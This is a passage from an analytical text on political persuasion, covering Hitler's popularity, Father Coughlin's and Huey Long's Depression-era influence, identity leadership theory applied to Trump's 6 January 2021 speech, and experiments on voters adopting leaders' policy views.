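Hitler spoke to the public less and less as the war went on, and this may have lost him some support, so the decline in his popularity does not prove that his speeches had been unimportant. But Kershaw argues that he spoke less because he had no more successes to announce, which suggests that even Hitler did not expect a speech to make up for a defeat.

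### Charisma and ordinary approval

The rise and fall of Hitler's popularity broadly fits Weber's claim that a charismatic leader has to keep proving himself. Weber was thinking mainly of a leader's immediate disciples, and Kershaw extends the idea to a whole nation. The overall pattern fits about as well with the simpler explanation that Germans judged the government by how they were faring, as King and colleagues argued they had before 1933. The idea of a myth is most useful for explaining what this simpler account does not, which is why Hitler got the credit for good news while his party got the blame for bad news.

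Hitler's rule does not fully fit Weber's account, because he stayed in command for more than two years after Stalingrad. By then he controlled the police, the courts and the army, and he could be obeyed without being admired. Longerich concludes more broadly that a dictatorship can carry out its aims without majority approval as long as most people do nothing to stop it. Kershaw gives more weight to Hitler's earlier popularity, which discouraged opponents and helped him free himself from the conservatives who had put him in office.

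## Father Coughlin and Huey Long in Depression America

The United States had a slump about as severe as Germany's, and in early 1935 ten million Americans, a fifth of the workforce, were still unemployed. By then Charles Coughlin and Huey Long were both popular speakers on national radio, telling people whom to blame for the slump. Brinkley (1982), in *Voices of Protest*, calls their following the most powerful popular insurgency since the 1890s. Yet neither man came close to national power, which suggests that a gifted speaker and a deep crisis are not enough to put a demagogue in office.

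### Coughlin's audience and his turn against Roosevelt

Coughlin began broadcasting in 1926 from his parish outside Detroit. At first he gave religious talks, but once the Depression began he spoke almost entirely about economics and politics, and blamed bankers for the country's misery. CBS carried him nationally from 1930 and dropped him a year later because he would not tone down his attacks. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936.

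In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, an economic study of Coughlin's broadcasts, Wang (2021) puts his audience at 30 million a week, but that figure is rough. In a Gallup poll of April 1938, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened regularly before the 1936 election, but they were recalling habits from at least a year and a half earlier. The volume of his mail is easier to trust as a sign of his popularity. According to Wang's dissertation, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), which contains an earlier version of the study, Coughlin received more than 10,000 letters a day in the mid-1930s and hired over 100 clerks to process them.

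In 1933 Coughlin told his listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". He wanted the government to take over banking and guarantee every worker a living wage. When the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's recovery program, did not go that far, Coughlin turned against him. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in transcripts of Coughlin's broadcasts. In 1933 about 66% were favorable and none were hostile, while in 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favorable. By then Coughlin was calling the president "Franklin Double-Crossing Roosevelt", according to the Social Security Administration's *Father Charles E. Coughlin*.

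### What the broadcasts did to Roosevelt's vote

Coughlin's turn against Roosevelt helps test his influence, because he had not chosen most of his stations in order to attack the president. Of the 33 stations he used in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, when he still supported Roosevelt.

Wang measured exposure by the strength of Coughlin's signal in each county, much as Adena and colleagues did for German radio. Counties with a strong signal tended to be near large cities, so Wang also calculated how strong each signal would have been without hills or mountains in the way. Among counties in the same state with the same unobstructed signal, differences in reception came mainly from the terrain between the transmitter and the county. The main analysis covers 1,978 counties outside the South, where Coughlin had no stations.

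Where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote, which averaged 57%, was 2.4 percentage points lower (95% range 1.3 to 3.5). Turnout hardly changed. The signal's strength was not related to how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no comparable effect. The effect was also larger where more families owned radios, as expected if the broadcasts caused it. With the South included, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and could be due to chance.

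In the quarter of counties with the largest share of Catholics, the loss was 3.4 points. Many Catholics presumably trusted a priest before he said anything about politics, so part of his influence came from his position rather than his speaking. Wang also told the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that the broadcasts had less effect in counties where more people could read.

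These results come closer to showing conversion than most of the German evidence does. Coughlin had encouraged his audience to support Roosevelt, and some of the people who turned away from Roosevelt in 1936 had probably voted for him in 1932. Others may already have had doubts that Coughlin only had to activate.

### A persuasion rate of 28%

To work out a persuasion rate, Wang needed to know how much a stronger signal increased Coughlin's audience. In the Gallup survey, people in states where the signal was one standard deviation stronger were 12.1 points more likely to say they had been regular listeners. Wang also estimates that 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt without the broadcasts. The calculation is therefore:

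f = 0.024 / (0.121 × 0.707) ≈ 0.28

In other words, about 28% of the regular listeners who would have voted for Roosevelt voted for someone else. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 11% to 46%. In the interview, Wang described 28% as very high for a news medium, since most studies find between 6% and 20%. But the study's own comparison table includes 58% for Fox News in the 2000 election and 65.4% for an independent Russian television station in 1999.

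The rate may be too high because it attributes every lost vote to regular listeners. People who tuned in occasionally, or heard about the broadcasts from a neighbor, could have changed their votes too. The rate also depends on people's memories and on signal strengths averaged over whole states.

Coughlin turned about 200 of every 1,000 regular listeners who voted away from Roosevelt. The German government's broadcasts of 1930 and the Nazi broadcasts of 1933 each shifted about 70 votes per 1,000 people, although Adena and colleagues counted everyone likely to share a radio, not just regular listeners. Even allowing for that difference, Coughlin is better evidence than Hitler that one man's broadcasts can change many votes.

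### Nine million votes promised

In June 1936 Coughlin announced a new Union Party. Its candidate for president was William Lemke, a little-known congressman from North Dakota. Two other leaders with large followings backed Lemke: Francis Townsend, who campaigned for old-age pensions, and Gerald L. K. Smith, who had been Long's chief organizer. In August, according to the Catholic University of America's *Father Coughlin's Concluding Saturday Night Radio Broadcast*, Coughlin promised to retire from radio if he could not win Lemke at least nine million votes.

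Lemke won 892,378 votes out of more than 45 million, less than 2%. He took 13% in North Dakota and under 7% everywhere else. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states.

This failure is compatible with a high persuasion rate. Wang estimates that of every 1,000 regular listeners who voted, about 707 would have chosen Roosevelt without the broadcasts, and roughly 509 still did. Brinkley read the letters that Coughlin's followers sent to Coughlin and to the White House, and found that for every person who began to doubt Roosevelt because of Coughlin's attacks, two began to doubt Coughlin. One member of Coughlin's organization wrote that he was for the president "first, last and always". Coughlin admitted that thousands of members had threatened to leave if he kept criticizing the administration.

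Most voters were also not regular listeners. If 30% were, a loss of 200 votes per 1,000 listeners would have lowered Roosevelt's overall share by about 6 percentage points. (Wang's figure of 70.7% implies a loss of 12 points, since Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties. That seems too large for an audience of this size, but using the smaller loss only raises the persuasion rate to about 31%.) A loss of 6 points would have decided many elections, but not this one. Wang calculated that if the signal had been one standard deviation stronger in every state, Roosevelt would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire.

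About five in six of the votes Roosevelt lost went to Alf Landon, the Republican, rather than to Coughlin's candidate, Lemke. The gain for smaller parties was too slight to distinguish from chance, except in the most Catholic counties, where it was about 1.4 points for each standard deviation of signal strength. Listeners could turn against Roosevelt without believing in Lemke, and Coughlin did little to build their confidence in Lemke, whom he called in one broadcast "the Impoverished leader of the impoverished Union Party".

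It may generally be easier to destroy trust than to build support, since a frightened minority of depositors can bring down a bank but a minority of voters spread across the country can't elect a president. *A Blueprint for Panic?*, a newer study that also uses Coughlin's radio signal, found more bank failures in counties where the terrain allowed better reception of his broadcasts.

### The barriers to a third party

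The Union Party was not on the ballot in 14 states, including New York and California, because it could not collect enough signatures. In seven others, Lemke had to run under a different party's name. Even where he was listed, supporters who mainly wanted to remove Roosevelt had a reason to vote for Landon instead, since all of a state's electoral votes normally go to the candidate who comes first there.

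German voters did not face this problem, because parties won one seat in parliament for every 60,000 votes. Lemke's total would have earned about 15 seats under that rule. The Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote in 1928 but still had deputies when the Depression began, while the Union Party won no seats to keep it going.

Lemke's campaign was also badly organized. According to Brinkley, reporters joked that the convention that nominated him had been a telephone call from Coughlin. The leaders competed for applause, and Townsend showed little enthusiasm for the ticket. The spring primaries had encouraged Coughlin, when 12 of the 32 candidates his organization endorsed in Pennsylvania won. But ten of those 12 were incumbents, and most would probably have won without him.

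### Roosevelt's answer

Roosevelt responded to the grievances that Long and Coughlin were using. In 1935 Congress passed old-age pensions, protection for labor unions and higher taxes on the wealthy, and the administration created a relief agency that eventually employed over three million people. Brinkley considers the tax increase largely symbolic and the pensions inadequate. Still, the measures made it hard to portray Roosevelt as a friend of the rich. Local officials, including the Democratic machines in several large cities, handed out much of the federal money, which gave them a reason to defend him.

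In Germany, by contrast, Brüning's spending cuts seem to have increased the Nazi vote. This suggests that a government can deprive a demagogue of support by helping the people he appeals to, but two countries are too few to prove it, especially since they differed in many other ways. Long and Coughlin may also have pushed Roosevelt to do more than he otherwise would have, in which case they influenced policy without winning power.

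Roosevelt was an excellent radio speaker too. He gave his first "fireside chat" eight days after taking office, to explain what he was doing about the banks. A woman from Ohio who had just been to a Coughlin rally wrote to warn Roosevelt that he was losing touch with the masses, and begged him, "Talk to us oftener." In Germany, Brüning could also use the radio, but he had nothing like Roosevelt's hold on listeners. Coughlin faced an opponent who was at least as persuasive as he was and could also offer people jobs.

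### How Coughlin lost the radio

Coughlin retired after the election, as he had promised, but returned to the air on New Year's Day 1937. Early in 1938, a Gallup poll found that 10% of families with radios listened to him regularly. That year he became openly antisemitic. His newspaper published the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery alleging a Jewish plot to rule the world, and he copied passages from a speech by Goebbels.

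Brinkley argues that antisemitism did little to build Coughlin's earlier following. Listeners could easily take Coughlin's attacks on "international bankers" to mean Jews, but in 1933 and 1934 he named Christian bankers and firms nearly 50% more often than Jewish ones, and his followers' letters rarely mentioned Jews. His greatest popularity therefore seems to have rested on economic grievance.

The later broadcasts may still have done harm. Wang found that, in cities with more than 10,000 people, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 made a city about 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to have a chapter of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, in 1940. Only 5.8% of these cities had a chapter, so the effect is large, though imprecise. Signal strength did not clearly predict where an earlier pro-Nazi group had chapters in 1934, before Coughlin became openly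 antisemitic. Counties with a signal one standard deviation stronger also bought about 17% less in war bonds per person in 1944. A few committed people can found a chapter, so neither result means that most listeners became Nazi sympathizers.

Coughlin had kept broadcasting without CBS by buying time on other stations. But in late 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that kept controversial issues out of sponsored programs. Almost no station would then sell him time, and he left the air in 1940. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the federal government banned his newspaper from the mail.

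The Church had been slower to act. Coughlin's bishop, Michael Gallagher, rarely rebuked him in public. Gallagher died in early 1937, and Coughlin soon accused the new archbishop, Edward Mooney, of censorship. In 1942 his superiors told him to give up either politics or the priesthood, and he returned to his parish. The broadcasters and the Church ended his public career, but they did not cause his defeat in 1936, when he still had his network.

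Coughlin's effect on elections seems to have outlasted his broadcasts. The table shows the estimated change in vote share, in percentage points, where his 1936 signal was one standard deviation stronger.

| Election | Roosevelt | Republican candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1936 | −2.4 | +2.0 |
| 1940 | −3.0 | +3.2 |
| 1944 | −3.4 | +3.3 |

The effect on the Democratic vote shrank after Roosevelt died in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972. Wang cites surveys in which people still linked Democrats with communism and with getting America into the war, as Coughlin had. That could explain why the effect lasted, but it is odd that it was largest in 1944, four years after he went off the air. Perhaps the war made his warnings more believable. Places with good reception may also have differed in some way that began to affect their votes only after 1936.

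Later broadcasters also built large political audiences. By 1964 the conservative preacher Carl McIntire was on more than 400 stations with an estimated 20 million listeners, according to the Cato Institute. In another dissertation chapter, Wang finds that radio stations for Black audiences increased Black voter registration in the South in the early 1960s, so political radio could have an effect without a star speaker.

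### Huey Long's machine

Long was also a gifted speaker, but unlike Coughlin he controlled a state. Louisiana elected him governor in 1928. He paved roads, built bridges and gave schoolchildren free textbooks, so his supporters could see what they had gained by voting for him. He also filled public jobs with loyalists and took part of their salaries for his political fund. After he moved to the US Senate in 1932, he kept running Louisiana through an obedient governor and legislature.

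Long's methods were often undemocratic. In September 1935 his allies put 42 bills before a special session of the legislature. One would have redrawn a judicial district to remove Benjamin Pavy, a judge who opposed him. His biographer T. Harry Williams saw him as a "good mass leader" who challenged reactionary elites, while many others called him a dictator. Either way, he kept power in Louisiana through public works, patronage and control of its institutions, as well as through speeches.

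Long had far fewer political resources outside Louisiana. In 1934 he founded the Share Our Wealth Society, which promised to break up the largest fortunes and guarantee every family a home and an income. It claimed millions of members in local clubs, but the clubs were loosely organized, and nobody knew how many members would do more than listen to the radio and write letters. Many of them also liked Roosevelt. Days before Long died, a club in Massachusetts wrote to Roosevelt that it would support him in 1936 whatever Long decided.

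The Democrats took Long seriously enough to commission a secret national poll in 1935 on how he would do as a third-party candidate. James Farley, the party chairman, later recalled that the poll gave Long three to four million votes. That is about four times what Lemke received in 1936 and might have cost Roosevelt some close states, but it is less than a tenth of all votes cast that year. A friend of Farley's who traveled through the South and West that spring reported that Long was hugely popular but people would not vote for him for president.

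Before Long could run, Pavy's son-in-law, Carl Weiss, shot him in the state capitol on 8 September 1935, and he died two days later. The poll suggests he would have lost in 1936, but it can't show how many people he might have won over in another year of campaigning, or what he could have done in 1940.

The fate of Long's two organizations is more informative. In Louisiana, his political machine won the next state elections easily under Richard Leche, a minor judge whom Brinkley credits with "modest talents". It lost the governorship in 1940 after a huge corruption scandal, but Long's brother Earl won it back in 1948. The Share Our Wealth Society collapsed almost at once. Long's heirs in Louisiana wanted federal money and an end to investigations of their taxes, so they made peace with Roosevelt.

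Smith tried to take over the national movement, and he was no worse a speaker than Coughlin. His speech at Coughlin's own convention in 1936 left the audience on its feet and screaming, and some reporters called it the finest "rabble-rousing oration" they had ever heard. But Long's allies had pushed him out of Louisiana without money, an office or the society's mailing lists, and he never revived the movement.

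## Leaders who speak for a group's identity

Coughlin and Smith were gifted speakers, but neither came close to national power. According to one theory from social psychology, a speaker also needs his listeners to see him as one of them.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Michael Platow set out this theory, called identity leadership, in *The New Psychology of Leadership* (2011). They start from the observation that people think of themselves as members of groups as well as individuals. Someone who considers herself a Republican looks to other Republicans to learn what a good Republican believes and does. She gives most weight to those who best represent what the party means to her, and little to an outsider, however well he speaks. *Examining the role of Donald Trump and his supporters* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) cites the psychologists Stanley Milgram and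 Hans Toch, who observed that a demagogue is unlikely to win over the riot police guarding his crowd, although they hear the same speech.

### The four parts

The theory has four parts, which the table summarizes from the definitions in van Dick, Lemoine and colleagues, *Identity Leadership Going Global*.

| Part | Shorthand | What the leader does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypicality | "Being one of us" | Embodies the qualities that make the group distinctive |
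| Advancement | "Doing it for us" | Puts the group's interests ahead of his own |
| Entrepreneurship | "Crafting a sense of us" | Defines who belongs and what the group values |
| Impresarioship | "Making us matter" | Creates events and structures in which members act out their membership |

A leader can be typical of a group in this sense without being an average member. In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt's advisers warned him against touring the country by train, because voters would see that he could hardly walk. He went anyway, and Haslam and his colleagues think he turned his struggle with his own body into a symbol of the country's struggle with the Depression. Scientific American's *Group Dynamics Lend a Leader Charisma* recounts that after Roosevelt's death, a reporter asked a mourner waiting for the funeral train whether they had known each other. "No, but he knew me," the mourner reportedly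 answered. The story illustrates the idea well, but voters in 1932 had enough reason to want a new president regardless of who he was.

Leaders can also redefine a group so that they seem typical of it. A rich man who can't easily pass as typical of the poor may still pass as a typical patriot, and if he persuades poor people to think of themselves mainly as patriots, he can speak for them. Haslam, Reicher and Platow call such leaders "entrepreneurs of identity".

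The last part, impresarioship, covers rallies, marches, uniforms and anything else that lets people experience the group. The Nazi marches through Hamburg are an example.

### Trump's speech of 6 January 2021

Donald Trump lost the US presidential election of November 2020 and claimed that his opponents had stolen it. On 6 January 2021, the day Congress met at the Capitol to certify the result, he spoke at a "Save America" rally in Washington. A crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol, and five people died. Haslam and colleagues use the speech to show how the parts of identity leadership work together.

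Trump first defined the group as American patriots and excluded Democrats, the "fake news media" and "weak" Republicans. Membership therefore did not follow party lines, since a Republican who voted to certify the election was excluded.

He then named "radical-left Democrats" as the threat, saying they were stealing the election and that if his supporters did not fight, "you're not going to have a country anymore." This presented his defeat as an injury to everyone in the crowd.

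Finally, Trump presented himself as the group's voice. He described his administration's record as something "we" had done, including the creation of the Space Force, a new branch of the military. He called "stop the steal" "a favorite term that all of you people really came up with", as if he were only repeating what they had told him. In the logic Haslam and colleagues describe, Trump represents America and his opponents are against it, so he can't have lost an American election fairly, and he is defending the country by contesting the result.

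The speech also gave the crowd something to do together. Trump said they would walk down Pennsylvania Avenue to the Capitol and give the weak Republicans the "pride and boldness" they needed.

Trump said "we", "us" or "our" 340 times in 10,940 words, about once every 32 words, and referred to the group's opponents 322 times. An earlier study of Australian elections found that winning candidates used these three words once every 79 words and losing candidates once every 136. Haslam and colleagues conclude that Trump relied on identity leadership far more than successful politicians usually do. But the comparison may reflect the occasion more than the speaker, because a candidate has to win over people who don't yet support him, while Trump was talking to people who had traveled to hear him.

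Haslam and colleagues also find a pattern in the speech and the crowd's statements that an earlier analysis had identified in Nazi ideology. A leader defines the group narrowly, places some people outside it, portrays them as a threat, presents the group as uniquely good, and celebrates the destruction of the outsiders as self-defense. They stress that the content was different. The Nazis defined Jews by race and murdered them, while Trump's supporters defined their enemies by political choices and wanted to destroy them as a political force.

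### What the crowd contributed

Trump used the word "fight" 20 times but never told anyone to break into the Capitol. At his impeachment trial, his lawyers argued that he had meant it figuratively and that the attackers had acted "of their own accord". The Senate did not reach the two-thirds majority needed to convict him.

In the "dual-agency" model of Haslam and colleagues, a leader builds a shared identity and sets a goal, and followers who accept both work out for themselves how to reach it. Haslam and colleagues reject the assumption that a leader either fully controls his followers or has no influence over them. They take the model partly from Kershaw, who found that Hitler avoided giving detailed orders. A Nazi official explained that people did best when they "worked towards the Führer", which meant guessing what he would want and doing it without waiting for instructions.

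The crowd in Washington behaved in a similar way. People interrupted Trump with chants of "Fight for Trump!", and when he talked about what Vice President Mike Pence should do with the election result, they shouted "Send it back!" Inside the Capitol, they looked for people Trump had named as obstacles or opponents. One man in the Senate chamber reasoned that Ted Cruz, a senator allied with Trump, "would want us to do this, so I think we're good." Others told fellow intruders not to trash the place. These people were improvising to do what they believed their side wanted.

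Milgram's studies of obedience give the model some experimental support. An experimenter told participants to give someone else what they thought were painful electric shocks, and everyone who was told "you have no other choice, you must continue" refused. Their refusal proves little by itself, because only people who had already resisted three milder prompts heard that order, but experiments designed to examine the question more closely pointed the same way. In later research by Haslam and others, the most effective prompt was that the experiment required participants to continue, which appealed to a scientific cause they had agreed to help.

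The study is much weaker as an explanation of 6 January. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the events afterward, mostly from second-hand sources, and can't establish what caused them. Their analysis of the crowd's language uses comments by 64 protesters in three press articles, and reporters tend to quote the most striking remarks. Yet they call it "inconceivable" that the attack would have been so ferocious, or perhaps have happened at all, without Trump's identity leadership.

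The timing also makes the speech's role less clear. Trump began at about noon, and people broke through the barricades an hour later, 20 minutes before he finished. Haslam and colleagues say that social media posts about unrest peaked at 3 p.m., which they describe as just after the speech. But by their own chronology, the speech ended at about 1:20 and the crowd had begun to invade the building by 1:30, so the posts could easily have been a reaction to the attack.

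This fits better with a model in which followers arrive with a strong shared identity than with one in which a single speech converts them. Trump had been calling supporters to Washington since 19 December, when he promised on Twitter that the protest would "be wild", and those who came were already committed.

But Trump had used much the same language of "us" and "them" at rallies for years, and those crowds did not storm the Capitol. Circumstances at least partly explain why 6 January was different, since he had lost an election and Congress was about to confirm the result within walking distance of the rally.

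Reicher told Nautilus that he could not know what Trump thought he was doing, but that research on social identity supports a direct link between the speech and the assault. That research consists largely of experiments and surveys in calmer settings.

### Do typical leaders seem more charismatic?

Platow, van Knippenberg and colleagues tested the link between typicality and charisma in two experiments, published as *A special gift we bestow on you for being representative of us* (2006). In the first, 203 participants rated a leader from their own group as more charismatic and more persuasive when the leader was typical of it. In the second, 220 participants rated typical leaders as fairly charismatic whether or not the leaders' rhetoric appealed to the group. Part of what people call charisma therefore seems to come from the match between leader and group, as Weber's emphasis on followers'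 recognition would suggest. The participants were rating leaders, though, and people can find a leader charismatic without changing their beliefs or votes.

Wider evidence supports this. Steffens, Munt and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing the social identity theory of leadership*, combined 128 studies with 32,834 participants and found that leaders who were typical of their group got better evaluations and more favorable behavior from followers. They describe the effect as moderate to large. It was stronger among followers who identified with the group, as the theory predicts, and when "typical" meant close to the group's ideal instead of its average member. It was weaker when the leader visibly served the group, so a leader who seems less typical may be able to compensate by working for the group's interests.

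The effect did not depend on contrasting the group with outsiders, so a leader apparently doesn't need an enemy to benefit from being typical of the group. Having an enemy may still help a demagogue in other ways.

Many of these 128 studies only measured correlations. But Haslam and colleagues point out that the effect also appeared in the large subset that experimentally varied how typical the leader was, which is good evidence that typicality can cause a better response. Leadership can also affect perceived typicality. In *A leadership looking glass*, Begeny, Huo and Ryan found that people come to see themselves as more typical of the group when others treat them as leaders. A politician who is already successful might seem typical for similar reasons.

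### A questionnaire in twenty countries

The broadest survey evidence comes from the Identity Leadership Inventory, a questionnaire with 15 statements about a leader, such as "This leader acts as a champion for the group." Van Dick and colleagues gave it to 5,290 workers in about 20 countries and regions, who rated their immediate supervisors on a seven-point scale. The answers fitted the theory's four parts well almost everywhere except Nepal. Workers who rated their supervisors higher also tended to trust them more (a correlation of 0.74) and to be more satisfied with their jobs (0.64).

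The questionnaire probably doesn't measure anything new. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with those for "transformational leadership", an older concept closely related to charisma, and its four parts correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.87. As with the charisma questionnaires, people who like a leader may rate him highly on everything.

Van Dick and colleagues tested for this by checking how much the inventory added to three older leadership measures. Those three accounted for 68.5% of the variation in trust, and adding the inventory raised this to 68.8%. Across six outcomes, the gain ranged from zero for burnout to 0.8 percentage points for workers' identification with their team. With more than 5,000 participants, even gains this small can be statistically significant. Van Dick and colleagues suggest that some of the older measures may partly capture the results of identity leadership,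 which would make this test too harsh. But they collected all the answers at the same time from the same people, so they can't tell whether identity leadership came before those results. They also studied supervisors, whom workers seldom choose, rather than politicians.

### Separating the theory from skill and conditions

Identity leadership can explain almost any historical outcome. Hitler was born in Austria and Trump is a billionaire, but because both gained large followings, one can say that they redefined the nation so that they represented it. If they had failed, one could say that they were never typical of it. Coughlin, for example, seemed to speak for millions of struggling Americans in 1935, and only the 1936 election showed how many of them felt closer to Roosevelt.

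Recent research has extended the theory to new settings without solving this problem. In *Performing populist leadership online*, Jaakkola, Sakki and colleagues (2026) analyzed 277 TikTok videos by Sebastian Tynkkynen, a politician in the right-wing populist Finns Party. They classified 90 as celebrating his supporters and only 13 as presenting them as victims. In other videos he joked about everyday life, or wept over childhood pictures, to seem ordinary and authentic. The study documents his methods but does not measure their effect on viewers. *Whatever your job is*, a 2025 study based on interviews with elite air force teams, found that members followed people who were credible as "one of us" more readily than people with higher rank. All of the theory's four parts except impresarioship appeared in the interviews.

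A fair test of the theory has to establish how typical of the group a leader seems before anyone knows the result. The theory's predictions then differ from those of accounts based only on skill or only on conditions.

| Situation | Skill alone | Conditions alone | Identity leadership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An insider and an outsider give the same speech | Both persuade | Neither adds much | The insider persuades more |
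| A leader fails | A good speaker can explain it away | Any leader loses support | A typical leader loses less |
| A popular leader argues against the group's values | He still persuades | His argument matters little | His followers resist |

The experiments on charisma support the first prediction, at least for how persuasive a leader seems. An outsider, whether human or AI, would start at a disadvantage. Wang's finding that Coughlin's broadcasts took more votes from Roosevelt in heavily Catholic counties also fits the prediction, although those counties may have differed in other ways.

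*License to fail* (Giessner, van Knippenberg and Sleebos, 2009) tested the second prediction in three studies. People judged leaders typical of their group to be more effective than less typical ones after a failure, but not after a success. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because neither skill nor conditions would obviously produce that pattern. It might also help explain why Hitler's popularity declined slowly at first, though censorship could have had the same effect.

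For the third prediction, Haslam and colleagues cite a Trump rally in Alabama in August 2021. Many of his supporters had come to see measures against COVID-19 as an attack on their freedom. They cheered when he said he valued their freedoms, but some booed when he recommended the vaccines. He told them that was all right, and the booing grew louder. Trump was the same speaker he had been in January, and his audience was similarly devoted, so a lack of skill or loyalty can't easily explain the booing.

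Mercier's simpler view, that people reject messages that conflict with their existing beliefs, would predict the same boos without any theory of group identity. Also, only part of the crowd booed, and nobody recorded how many of the others became more willing to get vaccinated.

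## How far followers adopt a leader's policy views

The Alabama crowd's boos are surprising because people often adopt policy views held by a leader or party they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. Holcombe (2023), in *How Do Voters Form Their Political Preferences?*, suggests that this might be common because one vote has no detectable effect on policy and the issues are often complex, so voters have little incentive to study them. Someone who trusts a party can save the effort by finding out where it stands.

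### Who follows whom

Suppose a senator favors a tariff and most of his supporters do too. They may have adopted his view, they may have chosen him because they already wanted the tariff, or he may have read the polls and adopted their view. A single survey would look the same in all three cases. Magazinnik's MIT lecture *The Rational Voter?* describes the usual solution, which is to interview the same people several times and see what happens after either the politician or the supporters change position. If the senator turns against the tariff, supporters who do the same are following him, while those who desert him cared more about the tariff.

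In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews of this kind to re-examine four cases in which campaigns seemed to have made voters judge politicians by a particular issue. He found little sign of this effect. Instead, the campaigns had taught some voters where the parties stood, and these voters then often adopted their own side's position.

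His book *Follow the Leader?* (2012) extended the analysis to US presidential elections from 1948 to 2008 and to elections in other countries. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University of California release about the book, explains that voters who learned they disagreed with their favorite candidate on a policy did not usually abandon him, but changed their view of the policy instead. In Magazinnik's summary of the results, voters who changed their minds about a politician's performance also changed their minds about the politician, while those who changed their minds about an issue did not.

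Some voters care deeply about policy, but Lenz thinks they decide how to vote before the campaign. Interviews that begin with the campaign would miss these decisions, so his results may understate how often people choose leaders for their policies.

Lenz also illustrated his argument with a single poll from 2012, in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. In that poll, 74% of respondents who wanted abortion always to be legal approved of President Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who wanted it never to be legal. This pattern appeared only among the roughly 60% of people who knew where the parties stood on abortion. Lenz says it can only arise if people change their opinions to match their votes. That claim is too strong, and the poll is weaker evidence than the repeated interviews, because people who follow politics closely may also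 hold more consistently liberal or conservative views for other reasons, such as religion or upbringing.

Democrats who watched the 1976 presidential debates tended to adopt Jimmy Carter's position on unemployment insurance. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, point out that Carter's arguments could have convinced them, or they could simply have learned what he thought and deferred to him. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to control what people hear.

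### Republicans and Trump's two kinds of cue

It is normally hard to tell whether American voters are loyal to a party or to its principles, because Republican leaders mostly take conservative positions. Donald Trump, however, had made both conservative and liberal policy statements, and Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real examples of each in a survey experiment. A Republican guided by conservative principles should follow Trump only when he takes a conservative position, while a party loyalist should follow him whether his position is conservative or liberal.

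The people most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The last group is the most surprising. Many people who call themselves conservative may mainly mean that they side with Republicans.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which builds on this experiment, found that people followed Trump less on issues that mattered to them personally when his position went against their side's usual ideology. When his position fitted that ideology, caring about the issue made them follow him more. A leader therefore seems to have most freedom to change his followers' minds on issues they care little about.

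Other Republican politicians had much less influence than Trump over Republican voters' policy views. After he broke with the party's support for free trade, many Republican voters changed their views too, although members of Congress objected. Agadjanian (2020), in *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do*, found that such objections had little effect on partisans' opinions compared with the leader's position. Telling people how complex a policy was did not reduce the leader's influence either. If this holds generally, established politicians have a better chance of stopping a demagogue before he leads their party than afterward.

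### Letters from real legislators

Survey respondents know they are being studied, and may think harder about a political message than they would at home. Broockman and Butler avoided this problem by working with eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest, who sent real letters to their constituents on official stationery. The researchers first surveyed the constituents by telephone, then randomly chose who would receive a letter stating the legislator's position on an issue. They used only issues on which the constituent did not already agree with the legislator. A week after the letters arrived, they surveyed people again without mentioning the letters until the end.

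The first experiment involved one legislator and 1,146 voters, 395 of whom answered the second survey. Those assigned a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator than those who received nothing (95% range 0.6 to 12.4).

In the second experiment, the other seven legislators wrote to voters about 17 issues, including the minimum wage, marijuana and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants. Some voters received a letter that took a position with only a vague claim that it would do good. Others received a letter with a fuller argument. One legislator wanted the state to run a pension plan for all workers, and the longer version of his letter described the success of the existing plan for government employees and argued that everyone who works hard deserves a stable retirement. A comparison group received a letter about the legislator's services and local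 achievements that took no position on any issue.

The table shows the differences from the comparison group in percentage points, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Brief letter | Letter with arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the legislator | +4.5 (−0.6 to +9.6) | +3.2 (−1.9 to +8.3) |
| Disagrees with the legislator | −7.1 (−12.4 to −1.8) | −3.5 (−9.0 to +2.0) |
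| Can identify the legislator's position | +10.8 (+3.9 to +17.7) | +13.7 (+6.3 to +21.1) |

The longer letters were not clearly more effective than the shorter ones, as they should have been if arguments were the main reason opinion moved. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, however, and many people may have skipped the arguments. The result suggests that legislators did not need arguments to move opinion, but it does not show that a good argument has no effect on someone who reads it.

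The effects look small partly because the letters raised the share of voters who could identify the legislator's position by only 11 to 14 points. The effect on voters who took in the message could have been much larger.

Constituents who had disagreed with their legislators rated them no lower after receiving a letter about the disagreement, and the results rule out an average drop of more than about 3% of the rating scale. A single letter is a mild test, though, and voters might react differently if an opponent reminded them of the disagreement throughout a campaign.

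These legislators were not charismatic national figures. According to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), constituents often do not know their state legislators well, and Butler expected larger effects for a president or a member of Congress. Larger effects would make sense if people defer to leaders they trust. But the letters show that an ordinary politician can influence opinion through his office, without devoted followers or a gift for speaking.

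### Danish parties that changed their minds

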